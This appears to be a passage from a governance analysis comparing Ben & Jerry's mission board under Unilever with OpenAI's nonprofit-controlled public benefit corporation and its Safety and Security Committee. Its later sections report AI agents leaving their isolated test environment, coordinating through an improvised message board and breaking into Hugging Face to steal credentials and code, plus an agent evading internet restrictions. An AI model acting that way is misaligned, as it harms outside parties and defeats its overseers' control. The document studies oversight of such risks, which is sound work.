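Employees are an imperfect substitute for the public. They may know about a danger before anyone else, and a catastrophe would harm them too. But they depend on the company for their income, and some own part of it, as many of Anthropic's employees do. In the earlier example, delaying the model cost a $100 billion company $3 billion, so an employee with $1 million in its shares would lose about $30,000. Loyalty to colleagues and managers can also matter. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the company's employees threatened to leave unless he returned.

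Choosing directors for the public would also be harder. A German company can give each of its employees a ballot, but nobody can list the people a future AI model might injure. Someone else, such as a regulator, a foundation or a group of trustees, would have to choose directors on their behalf, and the public would have no direct way to remove a director who served them badly.

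## Ben & Jerry's independent board

Unilever, a consumer-goods multinational, bought the Vermont ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed that independent directors would look after its social mission. Those directors chose their own successors, so neither shareholders nor employees could vote them out. The two sides settled their disagreements in private for about twenty years, then fought in public from 2021. By January 2026 the independent directors were no longer on the board.

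The founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, would have preferred to stay independent. Page and Katz's *The Truth About Ben & Jerry's* (2012) treats as legend the story, often told by campaigners for new kinds of company, that corporate law forced the board to accept Unilever's bid. Unilever paid $43.60 a share, or $326 million after cash and option proceeds, according to Just Food. The board also negotiated a clause under which a rival bid counted as superior only if it was worth more to stockholders and no worse for the company's other stakeholders. Ben & Jerry's was a Vermont company, and a Delaware board with a Revlon duty could hardly have signed that clause.

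### What the board could decide

Cohen (2022), in *Declaration of Ben Cohen*, gave a New York court the full agreement. It created a board of eleven:

- **Seven independent directors**, drawn from the old board and people its members picked.
- **Two directors** chosen by a firm called Meadowbrook Lane.
- **One director** chosen by Unilever.
- **The chief executive**, whom Unilever appointed.

Directors served one-year terms. Each year a majority of the independent directors nominated the candidates for their own seven seats, and Unilever, as the only shareholder, had to elect them. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors requested it in writing.

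With seven of the eleven votes, the independent directors could win any vote on the board. But Unilever had the last word on many of the matters that a board normally decides, and few people could enforce the agreement:

| Matter | Who had the last word | Who could enforce the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Social mission | The board had "primary responsibility" and worked with the chief executive | Unilever or Ben & Jerry's |
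| New products, product standards, marketing content, use of the trademark | The chief executive, but the board could veto harm to the brand's "essential integrity" | Unilever or Ben & Jerry's |
| Hiring, paying and dismissing the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting two directors | Unilever or Ben & Jerry's |
| Annual business plan | Unilever, if talks with the board failed | Unilever or Ben & Jerry's |
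| Choice of independent directors | The independent directors | Anyone on the board just before the breach, or a rejected nominee |
| Jobs, wages and a presence in Vermont | Fixed by the agreement | Henry Morgan and Jeff Furman, acting jointly |

Unilever also controlled finances, operations and everything else the agreement did not give to the board.

The scope of the social mission was vague. A list of examples included a compostable ice-cream tub, opposition to a growth hormone for cows, and scoop shops run by nonprofits. The list did not mention foreign policy, but the agreement let the mission evolve if it stayed consistent with the company's history. The mission statement in the company's articles of incorporation also included support for "nonviolent ways to achieve peace and justice".

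The company had to give at least $1.1 million a year to charity, adjusted for inflation and sales. For example, if producer prices rose by half and sales doubled, it would owe $3.3 million. The board divided this money between the Ben & Jerry's Foundation and other causes. After ten years, the company could stop paying if Unilever reasonably found the foundation's work unacceptable.

Two directors, Morgan and Furman, could enforce the agreement's promises to employees and its $5 million fund for socially minded businesses, but not its clauses on the mission or the brand. Only the companies that had signed the agreement could enforce those clauses, and Unilever owned Ben & Jerry's outright. The same companies could also amend the mission clauses without anyone else's consent. Food Online (2000) greatly overstated the directors' right when it reported that they could sue Unilever, at Unilever's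 expense, if it violated the agreement.

### The Israeli licence

In July 2021 the independent directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. They considered sales in what Ben & Jerry's called "Occupied Palestinian Territory" inconsistent with the company's mission and wanted to end them. The agreement gave them some support, since it let them stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark.

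Opponents of the decision organised their own boycotts. Seven states, including Florida, Texas and New York, sold a total of almost $1 billion in pension-fund holdings in Unilever, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026).

In 2022 Unilever sold the brand and distribution rights directly to the Israeli licensee, which could then sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories permanently, as RetailDetail's *Rechter verwerpt meeste klachten Ben & Jerry's tegen Unilever* recounts. The 2000 agreement let the board block actions "by the CEO", but did not expressly let it block a deal that Unilever made itself. Ben & Jerry's had also granted Unilever an international licence as part of the original sale.

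Ben & Jerry's sued that July, and in August the judge refused to suspend the transfer while the case continued. The two sides settled in December, so no court decided whether the veto covered Unilever's own deals. The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott* reports that the settlement ensured that sales would continue across Israel and the West Bank. A judge later dismissed a separate suit by a Unilever shareholder, who claimed the company had misled investors by not disclosing the boycott immediately.

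Fried and Reiter conclude in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted, because a licence that would have expired became a permanent right. That is correct if the directors wanted to stop the sales. If they mainly wanted to keep their own company from taking part, the result was less clearly a defeat, since the licensee now sold the ice cream under its own rights.

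### How much the dispute cost Unilever

In their account of the dispute, Fried and Reiter also report that Unilever's chief executive resigned and the company lost billions in market value. Gioino reports that the shares fell 8% in the first week and more than a fifth over six months, and puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion. Neither account separates the effect of the dispute from that of other news about Unilever.

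Other important news came at both ends of those six months. Three days after the directors' announcement, Unilever warned investors that rising raw-material costs would squeeze its profit margin, so the first week's fall in the share price reflects both events. In January 2022 the public learned that Unilever had offered £50 billion for the consumer-health business of the drug company GSK. Many investors disliked the bid, and the shares dropped sharply.

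The size of the loss is another reason for doubt. Fried and Reiter point out that it was far more than Ben & Jerry's was ever worth. Even destroying the brand could not account for it, so the dispute would also have had to damage sales of Unilever's other products or investors' trust in its managers. The divestments don't explain much either, because they equalled only about 4% to 5% of the reported loss, and when a pension fund sells shares, another investor buys them.

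A better estimate would compare Unilever's shares with those of similar companies on days when the dispute was the only major news. Unilever was worth well over $100 billion, so a 1% fall would have cost its shareholders more than $1 billion. The dispute could therefore have been expensive for them without causing most of the decline.

The evidence about the chief executive, Alan Jope, is no stronger. In September 2022, fourteen months after the directors' decision, he announced that he planned to retire. By then investors had criticised him over the failed GSK bid, and the activist investor Nelson Peltz had joined Unilever's board. The ice-cream dispute probably added to the pressure on Jope, but the failed bid explains his departure at least as well.

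### Public statements and the chief executive

In November 2024 Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever again, this time over the ice cream maker's freedom to speak. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) describes allegations that Unilever censored protests against the war in Gaza and tried to suppress criticism of Donald Trump at the start of his second presidential term. Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's.

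The agreement let the board block marketing material it thought would harm the brand, but did not expressly let it order the company to publish anything. The employees who ran the company's website and social media accounts worked under a chief executive whom Unilever appointed. The directors could argue that their responsibility for the social mission covered public statements, but they had no staff of their own to issue them.

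They also accused Unilever of dismissing the chief executive, David Stever, because he supported the company's activism. Unilever replied that he had resigned voluntarily. The agreement required Unilever to consult two directors in good faith before replacing him. If it only informed the board of a decision it had already made, it broke the agreement. But even if it had fully consulted the directors, Unilever could have replaced him against their wishes.

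Greenfield resigned in September 2025. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that Ben & Jerry's had spoken out for more than twenty years under Unilever, partly because of the agreement he and Cohen had negotiated, and that this independence was now gone. The relevant terms had not changed in that time. Unilever had accepted the company's activism for two decades, or at least preferred to settle disagreements privately, but the agreement gave the directors few ways to force Unilever to keep doing so.

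### The spin-off and the new board

Unilever announced in March 2024 that it would separate its ice-cream division, which became The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Cohen has said that he wants to buy Ben & Jerry's back, but Magnum has refused to sell. Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* that Unilever kept 19.9% of Magnum. Unilever is therefore less exposed to the directors' decisions than it was before.

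New rules also limited independent directors to nine years, including time already served. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that this forced out three of them, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal, who had joined in 2008. By late January six of the eight board members had left, and the remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever.

The 2000 agreement barred the owner from removing independent directors unless their colleagues requested it. A term limit can force directors out without formally removing them, because they must be re-elected every year and the new rule makes some of them ineligible. The directors called the changes part of a campaign to "censor, intimidate and purge" the board, in a complaint quoted by BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). Magnum said it was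 only bringing the company's governance into line with the agreement and its usual standards.

Mittal sued for defamation in March 2026, alleging that Unilever had threatened to tell the public she was being removed for financial misconduct unless she left voluntarily, as Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026) reports. Unilever and Magnum have asked the court to dismiss her case. Magnum accused her of abusive and discriminatory conduct, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

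The Ben & Jerry's Foundation joined the directors' lawsuit after Magnum stopped its funding. In July the foundation said its operations were at risk, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) names the company, the independent directors and the foundation as plaintiffs. On 21 August Judge Kevin Castel held that neither the directors nor the foundation had the right to sue on the company's behalf. He dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, mostly about how Ben & Jerry's operates. The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules. They may also sue on their own behalf over the $2.5 million for Ben & Jerry's and the $2 million to support Palestinian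 almond farmers that Unilever allegedly owes under the 2022 settlement. Magnum has replaced Unilever as the main defendant.

Five days later, Ben & Jerry's (2026) announced three new independent directors, whom it had found through a search firm. All three had experience in social justice or civil rights. Cohen called the appointments improper. A spokeswoman replied that Magnum had played no part in them, according to Nieuws.nl's *Oprichter Ben & Jerry's niet blij met nieuwe directeuren ijsmerk*.

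Under the 2000 agreement, independent directors fill vacancies in their own group, but the clause does not cover what happens if none are left. The drafters had a rule for this during the short period between Unilever's purchase of the shares and the completion of the merger, when the other directors would choose replacements, but they did not repeat it for the permanent board.

*Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports that the company also intends to replace the foundation entirely. Cohen sees this as another attack on the mission's independence, while the company says it remains committed to progressive values.

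Ben & Jerry's recent campaigns give the company's position some support. In Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026), a spokesperson cited its stands on immigration enforcement, refugees and voting rights, and a post criticising the Trump administration that same week. Ben & Jerry's is clearly still an activist brand, and the dispute is over who decides which causes it takes up, particularly when a cause could cost the owner money.

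### How an owner can bypass a mission board

The independent directors had authority over the company's mission, but Unilever controlled most of the means of carrying it out. Unilever could sign contracts, choose the chief executive and set the budget. When the directors blocked one approach, it could often achieve its goal with another.

An AI company's safety board could face the same problem. Suppose a technology group buys the company with the unreleased model and gives an independent board a veto over any release the company's chief executive proposes. The board blocks the model after reading the testers' report. The group then licenses the model to another subsidiary, whose chief executive releases it without needing the board's approval.

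The group could also weaken the board before it reached a decision, by replacing the chief executive with someone who sent the board less information or by cutting the budget for testing. The directors might still have a veto, but they would lack the information to know when to use it.

Lawyers could close many of these gaps when drafting the sale agreement:

- **Contracts.** The veto would bind the parent group and all its subsidiaries, and would cover any licence or transfer of the model.
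- **Executives.** The group would need the board's consent to appoint or dismiss the chief executive and the head of safety testing.
- **Budget.** The group would pay a fixed amount for testing each year, whether or not it approved of the board's work.
- **Succession.** The group could not change the eligibility rules without the directors' consent, and a named outside body would fill the seats if they all became vacant.
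- **Enforcement.** Each director could sue over any breach, including after losing her seat, and the group would pay her reasonable legal costs.

Van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, found that control over the board's membership had protected Ben & Jerry's mission much better than other contractual promises. Her article appeared before the term limits took effect. Most of the independent directors' seats were empty within a year, which suggests that the strength of the right to choose successors depends on the rules about who may serve.

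As in the earlier sale to a careful bidder, terms this strong would probably lower the price. The buyer would also have less protection if the directors were wrong about a danger or used a safety veto to advance some other cause. Fried told Gioino that Ben & Jerry's directors "could do whatever they wanted", however much damage they did to Unilever. Unilever's transfer of the Israeli rights shows that this was an exaggeration, but Fried's description would be closer to the truth for a board with all five protections.

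Van den Hoek advises founders to keep control themselves if they want a company to go on serving a social purpose. She accepts that Ben & Jerry's could have negotiated better protection in 2000, but she thinks the decision to sell to Unilever made the outcome inevitable.

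## OpenAI: a nonprofit that appoints the board of a public benefit corporation

Ben & Jerry's independent directors could not hire the chief executive or set the budget. The directors responsible for OpenAI's mission had far more power, because they ran a charity that controlled the whole business. In November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but had to take him back within five days. Two years later the business became a PBC, on terms that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had helped negotiate.

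### A charity in control of a business

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. The nonprofit has no stockholders, and its directors choose their own successors. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a coalition of former employees and advocacy groups, quotes the nonprofit's legal purpose, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

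Donations could not pay for the computers OpenAI needed, so in 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary, a limited liability company (LLC). Investors could earn returns up to a cap, and any profit above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board.

The LLC's operating agreement put the mission above every other duty, as Not For Private Gain pointed out in a later letter. OpenAI's directors could therefore have held back the unreleased model for the public's sake without weighing the investors' losses, as a PBC's directors would have to. The nonprofit had also reserved AGI for itself, so Microsoft, the largest investor, had rights only to OpenAI's other technology.

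### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors voted to dismiss Altman and remove OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chair of the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They said in a public statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. No investor had the legal power to overrule them.

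But others controlled most of what the business needed. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. Fried and Reiter report that 700 of 770 employees threatened to leave. Even Sutskever signed their letter. The employees also had money at stake, since investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Some investors considered suing the board, but their case would have been weak because they had invested under an operating agreement that put the mission first.

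If the employees had left, the directors would have kept control of a charity with hardly any researchers, and Microsoft would have gained the researchers without taking on the charity's mission. The directors gave way and Altman returned. Of the four who had voted to remove him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

Accounts of the directors' reasons differ. Fried and Reiter think they acted partly out of concern for safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI hired to review the episode, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a loss of trust, not a concern about product safety. It found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Toner said two months later that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. These accounts are compatible, because directors who cannot rely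 on what the chief executive tells them cannot oversee safety, even if no particular model worries them.

Sutskever gave more details in October 2025, when Musk's lawyers questioned him under oath for a lawsuit against OpenAI. He testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. At the outside directors' request, he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, with much of the evidence coming from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He described the board as inexperienced and its process as rushed. He also recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, Toner replied that this could be consistent with the mission. Her reply was a defensible statement of a charity director's duty, but the employees had no such duty, and most of them wanted the company to survive.

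The failure was partly due to poor preparation. If the directors had published their evidence on the first day, they might have kept more of the staff, or at least persuaded Microsoft to wait. But no legal document could have forced the researchers to stay, and the structure OpenAI adopted afterwards cannot do so either.

### The restructuring of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The business would become a PBC, and the nonprofit would own shares in it and run charitable programmes in health care, education and science. Former employees and advocacy groups asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general in a letter that the nonprofit would stay in control.

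The change took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the LLC is now OpenAI Group PBC. The terms are in the PBC's certificate of incorporation and in two agreements with the states. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a signed contract with the nonprofit. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments she obtained in return.

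| | PBC under Delaware's default rules | OpenAI Group PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses directors | Stockholders | The Foundation |
| Who can remove them | Stockholders | The Foundation, or two-thirds of stockholders within limits |
| Safety decisions | Balance three interests | Consider only the mission |
| Other decisions | Balance three interests | Same |
| Report on the public benefit | Every two years, to stockholders | Every year, to the public |
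| Public official who speaks for the beneficiaries | None | Attorneys general, through the Foundation |

The Foundation's power to appoint every director comes from a special class of shares, Class N, and it would have that power even with 1% of the equity. After the restructuring, the Foundation held 26% of the equity, Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The 74% held by others is a share of ownership, although Fortune (2026) described it as control that the Foundation had ceded.

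The OpenAI Foundation's power to remove directors is less secure than OpenAI's description suggests. OpenAI states that the Foundation can replace directors at any time, which is true, but other stockholders can also remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites a clause of the certificate of incorporation that lets two-thirds of stockholders dismiss a director, as long as stockholders other than the Foundation remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

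This would be difficult in practice. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against the removal, the other holders, who own 74%, would need 66.7% of all votes. About 90% of their votes would have to go against the director, so they could not succeed without Microsoft. OpenAI has since sold new shares, which may have reduced the Foundation's stake to about 22%, in which case the others would need about 86% of their votes. Even if they won, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

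The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company, issue more Class N shares or, with an exception for some acquisitions, create new shares that vote on directors. These rights would close several of the gaps that Unilever exploited at Ben & Jerry's. But they last only as long as the Foundation holds its Class N shares, and the memorandum does not stop the Foundation's board from giving those shares up. California must get 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission or a charter amendment that weakens the shares. This requirement does not expressly cover surrendering the shares, although Delaware is entitled to advance notice of any significant change in governance.

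### Two boards with nearly the same members

By September 2026, the Foundation had ten directors and had appointed nine of them to the PBC's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. If the PBC's directors neglected the mission, the people with the power to dismiss them would be those same nine directors and Kolter.

Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, thinks this overlap significantly undermines the power to hire and fire. An advantage of the overlap is that the Foundation's directors see everything the PBC's board sees, because they are also the PBC's directors.

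The nine people who sit on both boards have divided loyalties. They owe their duties as Foundation directors to the mission and the public, but as PBC directors they must also consider investors' returns on most subjects. The memorandum requires them to take yearly training on the difference from the PBC's chief compliance officer and an outside lawyer. In its September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain (2026) counts six of the Foundation's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. For example, the chair, Bret Taylor, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's company Quora is a major customer.

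The Foundation will receive more shares if the PBC's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain argues that this could bias the Foundation towards speed. Its existing stake is a larger incentive. If that stake is worth roughly $190 billion, as the coalition estimates, a delay that reduced OpenAI's value by 3% would cost the Foundation $5.7 billion, more than five times what it planned in March 2026 to spend over the following year.

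By late October 2026, both states required a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021, joined the Foundation's board on 9 September. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that he attends the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment fits Delaware's version of the condition, which requires two directors outside the PBC's board. California's version refers to "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano does not count, and one of the nine would have had to leave the PBC's board.

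### When directors may consider only the mission

The PBC's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. The same rule applies to members of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

Suppose releasing a model carries a 0.1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, an expected public loss of $1 billion. Waiting six months would remove the risk but cost stockholders $3 billion and deprive users of benefits worth $400 million. Directors of another PBC, balancing these interests, could lawfully decide that the stockholders' $3 billion outweighs the danger and release the model. OpenAI's directors must leave out the $3 billion and weigh $1 billion of expected damage against $400 million of lost benefits, which favours waiting.

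If users would lose $2 billion by waiting, the mission itself would favour the release. The rule requires directors to consider whether AGI will benefit humanity, not to be cautious, so they can argue that an early release spreads its benefits, pays for safety research or keeps a less careful rival from taking the lead. They can then count lost revenue as a loss to the mission. A judge would struggle to tell an honest argument of this kind from a pretext, much as judges already accept ordinary directors' claims that safety spending will eventually pay off.

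The rule's scope is also unclear. Releasing a dangerous model is plainly a safety issue, but the size of the testing budget, a military contract or a campaign against new regulation may or may not be. If the directors decide that a matter is not a safety issue, they go back to balancing interests. *Not For Private Gain* criticizes the rule for not expressly covering lobbying.

An investor could also challenge the rule's validity, because OpenAI's charter requires directors to ignore at least one of the three interests in section 365(a). The memorandum relies on section 141(a), under which the board manages the company except as the law or the charter provides otherwise. The investor could reply that section 141(a) lets a charter give decisions to someone else but not remove a duty that the PBC statute imposes. OpenAI has a good answer, since its investors accepted shares on these terms, but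 Delaware's courts have not settled the question.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation can also act through its Safety and Security Committee, which can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release "even ... where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". A contract between the Foundation and the PBC gives the Committee what the memorandum calls an effective approval right over the PBC's safety and security actions.

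This arrangement avoids the problem that Footprint's early investors had, whose veto depended on a director who owed duties to all stockholders. The Committee acts for the Foundation, a stockholder with its own contract, and the Committee's members owe their duty to the mission. Kolter chairs the Committee. Both states insisted that the chair not sit on the PBC's board, but he may attend all of its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

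The Committee's other members may sit on the PBC board. When OpenAI made the Committee independent of management in September 2024, it named D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman alongside Kolter, and all three are PBC directors. Christiano has since joined. If the membership has not otherwise changed, three of the five members would be responsible for halting releases that they might also be promoting as directors of the company.

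OpenAI has not published the contract or the board resolution that defines the Committee's authority, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Committee must approve every important model in advance or can only step in when it has concerns.

The best evidence that the Committee uses its power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Musk's lawsuit. He said that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", that requests for more data had delayed other models, and that he had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain quotes this testimony and treats it as encouraging, but notes that the reasons for the delays and their dates are not public. The delays may therefore have come before the 2025 restructuring.

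Even so, a delay to one model gives employees much less reason to leave than Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023, which threatened the whole company and led them to rebel within days. Directors are more likely to use a limited power that they can use repeatedly, but small delays are weak evidence of what would happen if the Committee blocked OpenAI's most valuable product for a year.

The Committee may also be too small for its job. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of Foundation staff assigned to help them oversee the PBC. The memorandum entitles the Foundation to use the PBC's staff and technology free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement between the two about how much the Foundation needs. The Committee formally has final authority over both safety and security, but Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial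 that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

### What the attorneys general can enforce

A charity has no stockholders to sue its directors, so the law gives that task to a public official. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and Jennings's office describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets or do business in his state. Neither attorney general needs to own stock or show a financial loss to sue.

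An ordinary PBC has no such supervisor, and neither does Anthropic, which has no charity above it. Governments can still enforce general laws against Anthropic. For example, California can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for each violation of the safety framework that state law requires it to publish. But no official can sue Anthropic's directors on behalf of the people named in its public benefit.

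At OpenAI the attorneys general have two grounds for action:

- **Breach of duty.** They can sue the Foundation's directors for failing the mission, for example by leaving reckless directors on the PBC's board or by letting the Committee ignore a dangerous release.
- **Breach of the agreements.** Disputes under California's memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the state's consent.

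Bonta's office can also question OpenAI regularly. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet with the office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. The office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review a change of control or a threat to the Class N shares.

These powers reach the PBC indirectly, because California's contract is with the nonprofit Foundation. The state would usually have to make the Foundation use its control over the PBC. A court would also hesitate to overrule directors who had studied a risk and accepted it in good faith. The attorneys general have a stronger case when OpenAI fails to perform a specific duty, such as publishing its yearly report, than when they dispute a judgment about how dangerous a model is.

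TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had failed to contain experimental AI systems adequately. OpenAI disputes the allegations. The suit will be the first court test of the 2025 terms if it relies on the memorandum or on charity law. It may instead rely on laws that apply to every company, under which Bonta could have brought much the same case against an AI firm with no nonprofit.

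### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk had already tried to enforce OpenAI's mission as a donor. He gave it $38 million in its early years, left its board in 2018 and sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of "stealing a charity". He wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the conversion to a for-profit business. By then he owned a competitor, xAI, so his motives were mixed.

After a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), any harm to him had to occur after August 2021 for his first claim, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for the third. The jurors found that it had occurred earlier. Their verdict of 18 May 2026 was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims.

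The case therefore ended without a decision on whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity. The verdict does not stop the attorneys general from suing, since they were not parties to the case. It shows why a donor is an unreliable guardian of a charity. The business had changed in stages since 2019, and by the time Musk sued over the result, the deadline for him to sue over the early stages had passed.

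Musk promised to appeal. In July the judge appointed a retired federal judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate, according to NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*. Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims for harassment were still pending then.

### The Hugging Face breach

The new structure faced a serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, and had made them less likely to refuse such tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access.

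Not For Private Gain's review describes the warnings that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. In May a team noticed agents using an improvised message board but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June OpenAI's incident responders linked suspicious activity to a hacking test and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking tests three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code from Hugging Face. OpenAI recognised that its models were involved only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

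On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced a review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". The public record includes no other role for the Committee in the affair, and it is unknown whether anyone told the Committee about the earlier warnings.

Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of incidents like this one. The evidence supports a narrower criticism, since the rule binds directors and employees made the recorded decisions to keep testing. Directors cannot weigh the mission in decisions that never reach them. The Foundation should have to explain why two months of warnings either did not reach its Committee or did not lead it to act.

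The Committee's best-known power, over releases, would not have helped much either, because the danger arose before any release. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but the company had not applied its usual monitoring to these tests. The Committee's oversight is worded to cover "model development" as well as release, so it could have insisted on that monitoring.

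Brockman said in November that OpenAI had since moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. On the day Bonta sued, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. If the Committee receives their findings directly, it could have a source of information that does not depend on OpenAI's managers.

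### Who ordered the pauses

OpenAI then slowed down several times, to its own considerable disadvantage. In August it stopped much of its work on Astra, its next major model, because the model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability and many of OpenAI's systems did not yet meet stricter security rules. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported. Days later, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

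| 2026 | Decision | Who decided, in published accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Let the hacking test continue | Incident responders |
| 7 July | Resume hacking tests | OpenAI, no body named |
| August | Pause Astra work that lacked stricter security | OpenAI, no body named |
| 28 August | Restart the largest training run | OpenAI, no body named |
| Late September | Pause work on the most capable models | OpenAI, no body named |
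| Late September | Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, no body named |

In its August announcement, OpenAI wrote that "we have determined" that Astra might be critically dangerous, where "we" could mean executives, the PBC's board or the Committee. None of these accounts records an order from the Committee or a vote by the Foundation. The Committee could have insisted on a pause in private. Less than three weeks before the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, its new member had written in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The timing is suggestive, but it is not evidence that he or the Committee made the decision.

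The pauses show that OpenAI will give up revenue for safety in some circumstances, but not that its legal structure was the reason. An ordinary board could have ordered the same pauses for business reasons after a break-in that made headlines around the world. Telling these explanations apart would require records made at the time, especially any that show whether someone argued for going ahead because of the money and whether the directors set that argument aside.

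Written rules played a smaller part than they should have. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, sets out when a model is safe to develop and release. In it, OpenAI promised an update with suitable safeguards before any model reached the critical level. OpenAI classed Astra as critical in hacking before publishing that update, so it was designing the safeguards while it already had the model. The Committee's power to go beyond the written thresholds matters most when written safeguards are missing, but the public cannot see whether the Committee used that power.

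### The planned stock market listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, when its latest valuation was $852 billion. The company said that it had not decided on timing and that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In September Altman ruled out a listing that year, calling it an "ill-advised moment" given concerns about AI safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

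The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *OpenAI ne zaman halka arz olacağını açıkladı* reports that Altman later said Wall Street's short-term expectations could conflict with slowing down for safety. New investors would have little legal power to stop a slowdown, since the Foundation would still choose the directors. The pressure would come through the share price, which affects what employees earn and how cheaply OpenAI can raise money for computers. In 2023 employees, rather than investors using their legal rights, defeated the board.

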